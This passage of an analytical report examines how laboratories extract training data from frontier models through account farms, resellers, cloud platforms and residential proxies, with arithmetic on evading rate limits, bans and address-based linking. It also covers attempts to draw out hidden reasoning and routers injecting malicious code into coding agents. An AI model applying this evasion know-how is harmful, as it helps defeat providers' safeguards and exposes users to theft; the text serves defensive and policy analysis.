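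Neither paper shows how to copy everything a leading model can do. Both started with student models that were already capable and focused on reasoning problems with short questions and checkable answers. Copying a model's ability to do long agentic tasks probably takes more exchanges, and much longer ones. Still, a lab that wants to copy one narrow skill might need only tens of thousands of exchanges, and several hundred thousand can improve a model across a range of subjects.

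Some of the campaigns collected far more tokens than R1's fine-tuning used. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that R1's own fine-tuning data came to 6.4 billion tokens. Lambert's estimate for the Claude exchanges reported in February, divided equally among the three accused companies, gives each 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the R1 figure. CNAS's argument that the exchanges, even divided this way, would exceed the R1 figure "by orders of magnitude" is therefore too strong.

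The companies also took unequal shares. At Lambert's average lengths, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained about 120 billion to 325 billion tokens, 19 to 51 times as many as R1's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained under 4 billion tokens, fewer than R1's fine-tuning data had.

The number needed also depends on what each answer contains. OpenAI compared students trained on exact reasoning traces with students trained on what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. Those given exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. An extractor who can get the traces may therefore need fewer exchanges. But attempts to get them often fail, and failed attempts also use up requests. One laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, sent Claude more than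 12,000 requests to test ways of drawing out its reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

### How low would the limit have to be?

To keep an actor with N accounts below Q exchanges in a time T, a provider has to set its limit so that

B + rT < Q/N.

N = 20,000 is a realistic test because the proxy network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The table shows the most each account could send in 30 days for the total to stay below each of three targets.

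| Target | Exchanges | Limit per account for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The collection behind *s1* | 59,000 | 2 |
| The examples behind R1's smaller students | 800,000 | 39 |
| The campaigns Anthropic reported in February | 16 million | 799, or about 27 a day |

These limits include the burst allowance. If each account's bucket held 50 permits, 20,000 new accounts could send a million requests in their first minute, however slowly the provider refilled the buckets.

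No company could sell an API on such terms. A coding agent sends a new request for almost every step it takes, so a developer could use up 39 requests in a single task. The cap of 27 a day would also get in the way of most serious use, and it would stop only a repeat of the largest campaigns known in February. An actor who found the limit too low could double the number of accounts, while an honest developer with one account would have to do less work.

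A provider can avoid some of this harm by applying a low limit only to new accounts, as Anthropic may do in its Evaluation tier. But an extractor can register accounts in advance and let them age. *Free tokens for sale*, a report by Okta, which sells log-in and sign-up software, lists ageing accounts to make them look legitimate as a known purpose of fake registration. A waiting period forces the extractor to plan ahead and keep more accounts in reserve. It also gives the provider more time to detect idle accounts, which may be its main benefit.

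### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists studied this weakness long before anyone sold access to language models. Microsoft researcher John Douceur's paper *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named it after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files and do work for one another. Such a network may keep copies of a file on several machines in case one fails or is malicious, but the copies give no protection if a single machine poses as all of them.

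In Douceur's model, a computer can identify strangers only by the messages they send. To test whether two identities belong to separate machines, it can give each a task that uses up some resource. For example, it can send each a puzzle that takes an ordinary machine a full minute and require both answers within that minute. The weakest honest participant must be able to pass the test, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants, rounded down to a whole number.

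The computer must also test all identities at once, because an attacker could reuse the same resources for tests run one after another and create as many identities as it likes. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how evenly resources are spread and how well the participants coordinate.

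Anthropic and OpenAI are central authorities for their own platforms, since nobody can open an account without them, so the impossibility result doesn't directly apply to them. But in an ordinary sign-up they check an email address, perhaps a phone number and a means of payment, none of which proves that two accounts belong to two people. Douceur's reasoning therefore carries over fairly well, with money in place of computing power. An account has to be cheap enough for a student or a one-person business, so an organisation with ten thousand times a student's budget can afford ten thousand accounts.

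A provider that checks a phone number only at sign-up doesn't know who holds the number a week later. It can refuse to accept the same number twice, which stops the simplest reuse, but Qian describes services that supply fresh foreign numbers to get around such checks. Document and face checks are meant to tie accounts to something scarcer than a phone number.

### Where the accounts come from

An extractor can buy accounts instead of creating them. Johnson reports that security experts at Google and elsewhere describe Chinese companies acquiring thousands of accounts on black and grey markets. Qian, who drew on public discussions and informal conversations, found that some specialists register or buy accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers or payment cards, and others run the pools through which customers send requests. Few people do more than one or two of these jobs. When an API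 provider shuts down one operator, the suppliers and customers remain.

False identities and stolen cards are the most obviously criminal part of this market, but much of the supply comes from people misusing ordinary offers. AI companies and cloud platforms give free credit to new customers, and discounts or larger credits to students, researchers and start-ups. Subscribers sell the usage they do not need. Resellers divide one flat-price subscription among several customers, because the subscription allows far more use than the same money would buy at API prices. Qian could not establish what share of the accounts comes from stolen cards.

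Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard that found two further sources. Some resellers pay for access and later dispute the card charge, so the provider loses the money after delivering the answers. Others send requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots. These resellers need no account of their own, since the provider counts the traffic against the company that runs the chatbot.

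Free sign-up credit could have supplied only a small part of the 16 million exchanges, unless Claude was much cheaper than six cents an exchange. Qian says Anthropic gives new API accounts a $5 credit, which would pay for 83 exchanges at that price. An extractor using only these credits would need about 192,000 accounts to collect all 16 million exchanges, eight times as many as Anthropic found, and more if the exchanges were as long as Lambert estimates.

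Start-up programmes offer much larger credits. According to Okta, Anthropic's range from $25,000 to $100,000, so one successful application is worth at least 5,000 sign-up credits. Applicants have to persuade someone that they run a company, which is harder to automate, but the larger credits justify much more effort. Anthropic said in February that fraudsters most commonly set up accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and that it had tightened its checks on all three.

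A stolen API key can be worth even more. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key. That would pay for 10 million exchanges at six cents each, and the thief would also benefit from the owner's good reputation and higher limits. Theft on this scale soon shows up on a bill, so the thief may not have long to use the key. But in one of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report, the attackers used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks.

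Bulk registration also leaves traces. Between June 2023 and July 2026, Okta logged more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts, an average of 93 a day, at a company that offers free trials of an AI video service. They came from only 251 internet addresses. Okta counted attempts rather than successful registrations, and it sells protection against fake sign-ups, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Still, somebody thought it worth automating registration for a service in much less demand than Claude or ChatGPT.

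### What an account adds to the price of a request

Suppose an account costs $2, carries 6 requests a day and survives for 30 days. It handles 180 requests, so it adds 1.1 cents to the cost of each. In general, an account that costs c, carries u requests a day and lasts W days adds

c/(uW)

to the cost of a request. An extractor who pays the list price of six cents for the exchange itself would barely notice the extra cent.

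If the provider bans the account after three days instead of thirty, the cost rises to 11 cents a request. The extractor can bring it back down by using each account ten times as hard, but busier accounts tend to get caught sooner. What matters is the product uW, the number of requests an account carries before it dies. Known campaigns vary widely on this measure:

- Alibaba's accounts carried about 1,150 exchanges each between April and June, which at $2 an account comes to 0.2 cents an exchange.
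- The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged 667, or 0.3 cents.
- Moonshot's relay accounts carried 56 each in the ten days Anthropic described, or 3.6 cents.
- In OpenAI's July case, each user sent four extraction requests over the two busiest days, which would make the account cost 50 cents a request.

The last figure is implausibly high for an operation that wanted large amounts of data. Perhaps the accounts cost almost nothing, or perhaps extraction was only a small part of their traffic, which would fit a proxy network with many customers. OpenAI may also have stopped the campaign before the operators had collected enough data to justify what they spent.

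Limiting each account to 39 requests a month would drive away most honest customers, but an extractor could still collect 800,000 exchanges in a month by using about 20,500 accounts. At $2 each, the accounts would cost $41,000, which is less than 1% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek published as its training cost. Even at $20 each, they would cost about $410,000, less than many of a large laboratory's routine expenses.

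Raising the price of accounts is therefore more promising than lowering the number of requests each may send. The two-dollar price is invented, though, and the real one will depend on which checks an account has passed and how long buyers expect it to last.

### Bans and replacements

Providers ban accounts as well as limiting them, so an extractor has to keep replacing what it loses. A basic result in queueing theory, Little's law, gives the rate. Over a long enough period,

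live accounts = accounts created per day × average lifetime in days.

To keep 3,500 accounts running when each lasts 30 days, an operator needs about 117 new ones a day. If the provider cuts that lifetime to 15 days, the operator needs about 233 a day. Faster detection therefore raises the operator's account costs in proportion, but it reduces the traffic only if the operator can't get new accounts fast enough.

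The Alibaba figures give a rough estimate of how long accounts actually lasted. Nearly 25,000 accounts in 45 days is about 556 new accounts a day. If 3,500 were live at once, as on the peak day in Anthropic's later report, the average account lasted a little over six days. The peak may have come after those 45 days, and some accounts probably existed before them, so the true average could easily have been half or twice that. At the invented price of $2 each, replacement accounts would have cost about $1,100 a day, for traffic that averaged 640,000 exchanges a day.

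A ban also has an awkward side effect, because every replacement arrives with a full bucket. If an actor goes through M accounts in total, with L of them live on average, the most it can send is

MB + rLT.

Each replacement account increases the first term but not the second, which depends only on how many accounts are live. If 25,000 accounts start with 50 permits each, their opening bursts alone allow 1.25 million requests. Starting new accounts with an almost empty bucket would remove most of this bonus, and honest customers would only have to start slowly.

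Anthropic uses the term "hydra clusters" for networks of fraudulent accounts built to survive bans. These networks spread traffic over many accounts, on Anthropic's own API and on cloud platforms that offer Claude, and a new account replaces each one that Anthropic bans. Anthropic says the breadth of the networks means they have no single point of failure. The US agencies described a similar arrangement in September, with traffic spread over multiple accounts and access paths, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

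When accounts last for days, taking a few hours to replace them reduces the network's capacity only slightly. Qian says that suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours of a ban, and that operators also retire accounts before the provider flags them. If each account lasts three days and takes six hours to replace, the network runs at 92% of full capacity. With spare accounts ready in advance, it loses almost no capacity.

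This also makes it hard to judge a provider's success by the number of accounts it bans. In November, OpenAI said that it had acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, and that activity had risen significantly over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable. By Little's law, 10,000 bans a week could mean 10,000 live accounts that last a week each, or about 43,000 that last 30 days. An increase in bans could result from better detection, more extraction or faster replacement of banned accounts. A provider would learn more from how many requests each account sent before its ban and whether the campaign's total traffic fell afterwards.

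An operator with a second pool of accounts can keep going after a mass ban, even though one-for-one replacement cannot immediately make up for the loss of a whole network. Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools. The first contained nearly 5,000 accounts, and its operators used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards to hide who was behind them. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

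Anthropic has not said how large the second pool was or how long the move took. A reserve pool is useful only if the provider cannot trace it from the first pool through links such as shared payment cards or addresses, so the two pools presumably had different origins. Since DeepSeek and Xiaomi used some of the same accounts, at least part of the capacity probably belonged to proxy services with several customers. In that case, Alibaba could have rented accounts that were already running and would not have needed to build its own reserve.

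## How do resellers and cloud platforms hide who is asking?

An extractor that rents accounts from a reseller does not have to appear in the provider's records. The reseller forwards each request under one of its own accounts, so the provider applies its limits to those accounts and cannot tell how much any one customer has collected. Lawful aggregators and cloud platforms can also hide who is asking through ordinary privacy and billing arrangements. On Amazon's main AI platform, for example, Anthropic cannot read the prompts that customers send to its model.

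### One request through a transfer station

Suppose a developer in Shanghai wants Claude to fix a bug. The developer buys credit from a transfer station, a grey-market proxy service that resells access to AI models, and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Qian explains that the developer then needs neither a foreign bank card nor a VPN, the usual way around China's internet controls. The station issues its own key, and the developer's coding tool sends requests to the station's server instead of Anthropic's, so Anthropic doesn't see the developer's connection to the station.

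According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), routing software checks the customer's key, picks an account from a pool, attaches that account's credentials and forwards the request. The customer's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the provider, so the router can read the whole exchange. Many routers also balance load across the pool and enforce a limit on each account. When one account nears the provider's rate limit, the router can switch to another, and the customer never sees a refusal.

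Many companies use this software to manage their own staff's access to several models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 unofficial resellers and found that 11 had built their services on open-source programs of this kind.

The request reaches Anthropic from the station's address, or from a home connection if the station uses one as its exit. It arrives under a pool account and is billed to that account's card or credit. Anthropic can still read the prompt, which may contain revealing details, such as an employer's name in the code. But it no longer receives the developer's identity, location or payment details with the request. It also can't keep a running total of the developer's usage, because the next request may come from a different account.

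The answer also goes back through the station, which can save or change it before passing it on. The developer has no reliable way to check that the answer came from Claude.

### Lawful aggregators

An aggregator such as OpenRouter also forwards requests to many companies' models through one interface. Qian distinguishes aggregators from transfer stations because aggregators have open agreements with providers and charge standard prices. Zhang and colleagues reserve the term "shadow API" for services that sell access through their own credentials, get round regional restrictions and do not disclose how they reach the model.

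Even a lawful aggregator can remove details that identify the user. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that an app can attach an identifier for each of its users. When a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hash, a scrambled string that stays the same for each user but is hard to reverse. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* similarly tells businesses to hash usernames or email addresses, so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one user without learning who it is.

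If an app sends a stable hash for each user, the provider can see that 5,000 requests came from the same person. Without the hash, all requests from an OpenRouter account share one identity, and a block that one user triggers can affect everyone else on the account. This gives honest app developers good reason to send it. But the provider has to trust the app to label its users truthfully, so the system works less well against a dishonest app than against a dishonest user.

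In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe aggregators that "automatically obfuscate user metadata to avoid detection". That wording makes a common privacy practice sound like deliberate concealment. CyberInsider also reports, citing the advisory, that the extractors themselves used automated tools to clean metadata, which would be much better evidence of concealment. A provider that receives a hashed identifier usually can't tell whether the sender hashed it to protect users' privacy or to avoid detection.

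### Cloud platforms

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells Claude and other models through its Bedrock platform. Anthropic delivers the model, and AWS copies it into accounts that only AWS staff operate. AWS's *Data protection* says that model companies therefore have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and answers. AWS holds the customer's account, address and payment records. Anthropic therefore cannot see the prompts an extractor sends through Bedrock, though it does receive those that a transfer station sends to Anthropic's own API.

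AWS is mainly responsible for detecting extraction on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as of November 2026 AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days for automated checks, and its staff may review anything those checks flag. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only flagged traffic. AWS does not share any of this material with the companies that made the models.

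Older Claude models get less scrutiny. AWS's *Data retention* gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose prompts and answers AWS does not retain. Yet most of the campaigns in Anthropic's September report targeted Opus models. AWS may still run automated checks on Opus requests, but without stored text it would struggle to compare prompts across thousands of accounts later.

Other cloud arrangements leave Anthropic with much more information. How much it can see depends more on who operates the model than on which cloud platform offers it. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that when Microsoft's cloud hosts the model, Anthropic still processes the prompts, reviews flagged content, and holds identifiers and billing data. AWS also offers a second route to Claude, which AWS's *Claude Platform* describes as Anthropic's own service with AWS log-ins and billing.

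Sellers can combine these routes. Okta found a reseller advertising access through a pool of Bedrock accounts, which it funded with the $100 credit AWS gives new customers. AWS would see a number of small new customers, and Anthropic would have no prompts to inspect. Only the reseller could know who was asking, and it might not, because it took payment in cryptocurrency.

The table sets out what the model's maker can see on each route.

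| Route | Account | Address | Payment | Prompt | Who knows the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | Customer's | Customer's | Customer's | Visible | The model's maker |
| Aggregator | Aggregator's, sometimes with a hashed user | Aggregator's | Aggregator's | Visible | The aggregator or the app |
| Transfer station | One from a pool | Station's or its exit's | Whatever funds the pool account | Visible | The station |
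| Bedrock | Held by AWS | Held by AWS | Held by AWS | Hidden | AWS |
| Transfer station using Bedrock | Held by AWS, one from a pool | Held by AWS, station's or its exit's | Held by AWS, often promotional credit | Hidden | The station |

### Switching when a route closes

An extractor can use several of these routes and switch between them. The US agencies say the Chinese companies used "automated failover" between providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators and transfer stations when a provider blocked one route. Failover software sends a request by another route when the first one fails. Businesses use it to keep working through an outage, and it can respond to a ban in the same way.

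Suppose a campaign uses k routes of equal capacity, and each runs at a fraction u of that capacity. If one route closes, the others can absorb its traffic as long as

ku ≤ k − 1, or u ≤ (k − 1)/k.

If a campaign has two routes, each has to run at half capacity or less for it to lose nothing when one fails. With four, each can run at up to 75%, so adding routes reduces the share of capacity that has to be held in reserve. This assumes that the routes fail independently, which they won't if several resellers draw on the same pool of accounts.

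Failover also makes it hard for a provider to tell whether a ban worked. If Anthropic bans a pool and sees extraction on its API fall by 80%, the operators may have given up, or they may have moved to Bedrock, where Anthropic can't see the prompts. The agencies do not say how often failover succeeded or how much traffic moved. Alibaba's switch to a second pool is the clearest public example, but Anthropic could watch it happen, and providers probably see less than that in most cases.

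### Who buys, and at what price

In Qian's account of the Chinese market, buyers include professors, students, hobbyists, tech workers and businesses that use the proxies for internal work. Some buyers are resellers, who buy wholesale and sell to individuals on shopping sites. Most buyers want a good coding assistant they can afford.

Zhang and colleagues provide some independent evidence that the market is broad. They searched the published code behind papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched other code for those APIs' web addresses and found 187 papers. Most of the authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where providers restrict access. These researchers put the addresses in public code under their own names, which a secret extraction campaign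 would be unlikely to do.

The usual price is one yuan for tokens that officially cost a dollar, or roughly 14% of the official rate. Qian reports prices as low as 5%, and the Bedrock reseller that Okta found charged a similar 5–15%. An extractor could therefore save money as well as hide. At 10% of the official rate, the tokens in the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would have cost between $150,000 and $2 million, compared with the earlier estimate of $1.5 million to $20 million.

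But such discounts may not be available for a campaign of that size. A reseller would need 200,000 promotional credits of $100 each to cover $20 million of tokens. A large buyer would soon exhaust the cheapest supply and have to turn to stolen keys, shared subscriptions or accounts that someone pays the normal price for.

Chinese developers describe the resellers' business as "one fish, three meals" because it makes money in three ways. First, resellers charge customers more for access than they pay for the accounts. Second, they charge for an expensive model while supplying a cheaper one, or bill for more tokens than the work needed. Third, they sell customers' conversations. Several developers told Qian that selling access mainly brings in customers and that the real profit comes from selling the conversations.

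That claim would explain the prices, but free credits and stolen cards could also explain many of them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of Qian's article, cautions that the article relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

### When the model is not the model

The evidence for substitution is better, though narrower than some summaries suggest. Qian describes Zhang and colleagues' study as an audit of 17 proxies, but the researchers identified 17 services and tested only three in depth. Across those three, they fingerprinted 24 endpoints, each offering a named model at a particular web address. Fingerprinting compares a model's replies to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more showed large deviations from the official version.

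On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through all three resellers. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not prove that every seller had swapped the model, since a badly configured service can also perform poorly. The researchers treat a fingerprint match as supporting evidence rather than proof. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so the study does not directly measure how often Claude endpoints are false.

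If a reseller secretly substitutes a weak model for Opus, a laboratory buying training data would train its student model on the wrong model's answers. The agencies say the Chinese companies ran quality checks to detect whether American providers had degraded their answers, and the same checks would help expose a dishonest reseller. A laboratory could also avoid the problem by running its own pool of accounts.

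### Why mixed traffic is hard to judge

Suppose a mixed network has 20,000 accounts, about as many as the one Anthropic described in February. If each account sends 100 requests a day and one request in ten comes from an extractor, the network carries 200,000 extraction requests a day. Without other traffic mixed in, those requests would fill 2,000 accounts, and a provider that inspected any of them would have a good chance of noticing the extraction.

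If the router instead assigns every request to a random account, each account receives an average of 10 extraction requests and 90 ordinary ones. The number of extraction requests per account has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, so about 97% of accounts receive between 4 and 16. Hardly any account stands out, since each also has many ordinary requests in its history. Real networks mix requests less evenly because many routers keep a long conversation on one account.

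Reseller traffic unrelated to extraction can also look like extraction. The operators of the fraudulent dating apps in Anthropic's September report reached Claude through Chinese resellers and generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. That is more than eight times the average rate of Xiaomi's distillation campaign. The apps' thousands of invented personalities worked through a fixed sequence of conversational stages, so a provider that looked only at volume and repetition could easily have mistaken the traffic for extraction.

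Mixing distillation requests with other customers' traffic hinders attribution more than enforcement. Reselling access breaks the providers' terms whoever the customers are, so Anthropic can ban every fraudulent account in a network without identifying which requests were distillation. Stolen keys are harder to deal with because they belong to real businesses, and cutting one off also interrupts its owner's work.

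### What an account count measures

Qian argues that American officials and companies have misread this market. Qian says the proxies already existed to serve a very large number of ordinary customers, and that Chinese laboratories are a small group among them. The White House memo of April 2026, as Lawfare quotes it, describes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities. Both the memo and Anthropic's February report present large numbers of proxy accounts as something a few Chinese laboratories arranged to copy American models.

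Anthropic's own evidence supports much of this. In September it acknowledged that a variety of organisations often use the same proxy networks. When it checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It adds, when discussing the biological cases, that such users routinely reach Claude through relays. Qian also notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April, which would make sense if many people in China were connecting through servers there. Most of Moonshot's 5,380 relay accounts also appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, so an account's apparent location is little help in telling a laboratory from a hobbyist.

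The argument changes how to read the account counts. The 20,000 accounts in the February network measure the size of a reseller's business. They are weak evidence of how many accounts an extractor needed, or how many will disappear if that extractor stops. The argument does not show that the laboratories extracted less than Anthropic says, because Anthropic also counted exchanges, and a laboratory can collect millions of those through a network that somebody else built for students.

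It also affects the averages in the previous section. If Alibaba sent only a quarter of the traffic on its accounts between April and June, each account handled about 104 requests a day instead of 26, which is still far below a typical rate limit.

If the market is mostly consumers, enough bans might persuade a laboratory to abandon a campaign, but demand from thousands of developers would keep the account pools in business.

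### Laboratories as intermediaries

In some of the September cases, a laboratory itself acted as the intermediary. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers. Its software checked incoming requests for signs that the customer was using an outside coding tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and sent some of those requests to Opus.

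This gives a laboratory's customers a stronger model's answers, and it lets the laboratory save the exchanges for training without having to invent any questions. The requests Anthropic receives are real people's work, so a system that looks for artificial or repetitive prompts would flag little until the laboratory added its own instructions to draw out Claude's reasoning.

Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations, and later replayed them through Claude. Many of these customers reached Xiaomi through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. A developer in Berlin who chose MiMo on a lawful routing service could therefore have supplied questions for a campaign against Claude.

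Anthropic says MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to harvest conversations. The choice of models is weak evidence for that, since customers in China have little need for a proxy to get Chinese models. The hidden ownership is stronger evidence, although a company might also hide a profitable business because it breaks its suppliers' rules.

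### Buying transcripts

A laboratory can also get a model's answers without querying it. Anthropic says that SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through intermediaries, which logged the conversations and sold them.

When Qian wrote, Chinese developers said proxy operators were systematically selling their logs, but nobody had verified this. Collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning were already circulating on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, with no clear indication of where they came from. In its September report, Anthropic named a buyer. This is still one company's account, and Anthropic has not published the price, the number of transcripts or the vendors' names.

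No rate limit Anthropic set on SenseTime could have prevented these purchases. The bound B + rT restricts how many requests an account sends, and a buyer of transcripts sends none. The original users did send requests, but each could have stayed well within the normal limits while doing ordinary work.

Copying widens the gap between the number of exchanges the provider sees and the number laboratories receive. If a reseller sells the same million saved exchanges to five laboratories, the provider sees one million exchanges, but the laboratories receive five million in total. Closing the reseller's accounts afterwards stops new exchanges but does not recover the old ones.

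A buyer of transcripts has to accept whatever questions people happened to ask. The seller may have substituted a cheaper model or sold the same material to a competitor. Ordinary logs also contain only the reasoning the provider showed, usually a summary. Moonshot had to send Claude further requests to recover the full reasoning behind exchanges it had saved, and those requests could still hit rate limits or be detected.

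Qian nevertheless thinks coding sessions are particularly valuable. They record how a model worked through a real engineering problem, often with a person checking the result. A lab that wrote its own prompts would have to pay people for similar feedback.

### The people in the middle

The relayed requests contained material that customers had not agreed to share with Anthropic. Anthropic found live credentials from several major Chinese companies in Moonshot's traffic. An engineer had entered them while building a system for a state-owned enterprise. DeepSeek passed on credentials for a Russian government database. Xiaomi's replays included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic found no indication that Xiaomi had exposed Americans' data. Some of the work was troubling, including surveillance by a user Anthropic thinks was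 linked to the Chinese military, but other users were doing ordinary office work.

Customers of unofficial resellers face a more direct risk, because a coding tool may carry out whatever instructions the reseller sends back. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine of them, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into the model's responses. That is about 2% of the routers, but the true share could be higher because two attacked only under certain conditions, which a short test can miss. Seventeen routers accessed AWS credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet the researchers controlled.

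An honest reseller can also expose its customers if it buys access from a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoys to see who would use them. The decoys attracted 2 billion tokens of traffic and 440 coding sessions, which revealed 99 credentials. In 401 sessions, the coding tool was running without asking its user to approve each step, so an attacker in the middle could have run commands immediately.

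Xie and colleagues have built a router that would remove much of this risk. It handles the readable text inside a sealed part of the processor that the server's owner cannot inspect, and the customer's software checks the seal before sending anything. The router blocked all four kinds of attack tested and added about six milliseconds to each request. The operator still chooses which account to use, so the provider would know no more about the customer than before. Resellers that profit from saved conversations also have a reason not to install it.

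## What do residential proxies add?

A transfer station hides its customers from the AI company, but its own requests still come from an internet address. If thousands of accounts connect from one rented server, the company can easily link them. A residential proxy sends each request through somebody's home or mobile connection, so the accounts seem to belong to unrelated households. This weakens controls that rely on addresses, but it doesn't affect the other evidence about an account. Public reports firmly tie residential proxies to only one part of one extraction campaign.

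### What a provider can learn from an address

A provider needs the IP address behind a request to reply to it. Five regional registries publish records of who holds each block of addresses (Mi, Feng and colleagues, *Resident Evil*, 2019), so a provider can usually tell a cloud company's address from a household internet supplier's. Commercial databases add a rough location, and blocklists record addresses that have sent spam or attacks. According to *Free Proxies Unmasked* (2024), security companies often use such records to decide which connections to allow, and they are less likely to block a home address than one in a data centre.

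An AI company can use this information to cap the requests or sign-ups it accepts from one address. It can refuse connections from countries it does not serve. It can also link accounts that share an address, as Anthropic did for its February report.

### How a home connection relays a request

The customer of a residential proxy service connects to the service's gateway. The gateway routes the request through a device in someone's home, which opens a connection to the destination and passes data in both directions. Only the home's IP address is visible to the destination, and the next request may go through a different home.

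*Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026) studied a large residential proxy service in which traffic is encrypted all the way from the customer to the destination. The home device that relays the data therefore cannot read it, whereas a transfer station can. An operator can combine the two to hide both its account, which the station replaces, and its IP address, which the proxy replaces.

### Caps, borders and shared addresses

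Residential proxies defeat a cap on each address in the same way that many accounts defeat a cap on each account, by spreading the traffic thinly. Between June and November 2017, Mi and colleagues paid for five residential proxy services and sent 62 million requests through them to their own servers. The requests arrived from 6.18 million addresses, or about ten per address in almost six months, and no API provider could set a workable cap that low.

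More recent networks can spread requests across even more addresses. *Measuring the NetNut takedown* (2026), by the proxy-tracking company Layer3 Intel, reports a count of about 1.2 million addresses an hour on NetNut, a service that the FBI shut down in July. Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day is about 125,000 an hour. A network of NetNut's size could have handled that if about a tenth of its addresses each sent one request an hour, though nobody has reported that Alibaba used NetNut.

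Residential proxies add less against regional blocks, because a rented server in a permitted country also has a permitted address. Anthropic found a bird-flu researcher in an unsupported region who reached Claude through a rented US server. The fraudulent dating apps sent their traffic through a US proxy for which Anthropic lists a single address. Home addresses would get round a block on all hosting companies' addresses, but an API provider can hardly impose one, since its customers' software often runs in data centres. A home address probably helps more at sign-up or on a personal subscription, where a data-centre address would look odd.

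Residential proxies most weaken the third control, linking accounts by address. Five thousand accounts on one server share an address, but behind residential proxies each can have its own. Even so, operators sometimes recreate the link by reusing proxies. Anthropic traced the operator of one reseller's account to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. An account also stands out if it appears to connect from several distant homes within minutes, which few real customers would do.

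A residential proxy does not change the API key, the payment card, the prompts or the timing of requests. If thousands of accounts send the same prompt template at the same times, routing their requests through thousands of homes does not remove that pattern. Alibaba's operators also disguised their sign-up and payment details, which suggests they did not expect home connections to be enough.

### What the AI companies have reported

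Anthropic's September report mentions residential proxies for only one distillation operation, the first of Alibaba's two main pools. That pool had nearly 5,000 accounts. Anthropic has not said which proxy network the operators used, how many addresses they had or how many of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges went through that pool. It also does not say that the second pool used residential proxies.

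For Moonshot and Xiaomi, the report mentions only "proxy services", which may send requests from homes, rented servers or both. The apparent location of Moonshot's accounts does not show which kind was used, since a server in Singapore would appear to be in the same country as a house there.

How much time residential proxies bought the Alibaba pool is unknown, because Anthropic has not said how long the pool ran before the ban.

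Cost is unlikely to have deterred other operators. One service in Mi and colleagues' study raised its price from $3 to $25 a gigabyte within six months. Even at $25, sending the text of a 25,000-token exchange, roughly 100 kilobytes, through the proxy would cost about a quarter of a cent. The same tokens would cost at least 25 cents at OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra. Formatting and encryption add to the data, and proxy prices from 2017 are only a rough guide, but the proxy would still be a small part of the bill. Wider use is therefore plausible, though low cost is not evidence that it happened.

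### How homes join the networks

Some people knowingly join a residential proxy network by installing an app that pays them for unused bandwidth, according to Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems*. Others accept the terms of a free app, VPN or media player without realising that it contains a proxy component. Proxy services also rent blocks of household IP addresses directly from internet providers.

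The components usually come as software development kits, packages of ready-made code that developers add to their apps. TechRadar reported that the operators of IPIDEA, which was among the largest residential proxy networks, advertised their kits to developers as a way to earn money. Apps containing the kits then enrolled devices in the network without users' knowledge.

Malware supplies many of the other devices in these networks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) warns that some devices carry malware before anyone buys them. The NetNut proxy network included smart TVs and streaming boxes. A device in such a network can also give strangers a way into other devices in the same home.

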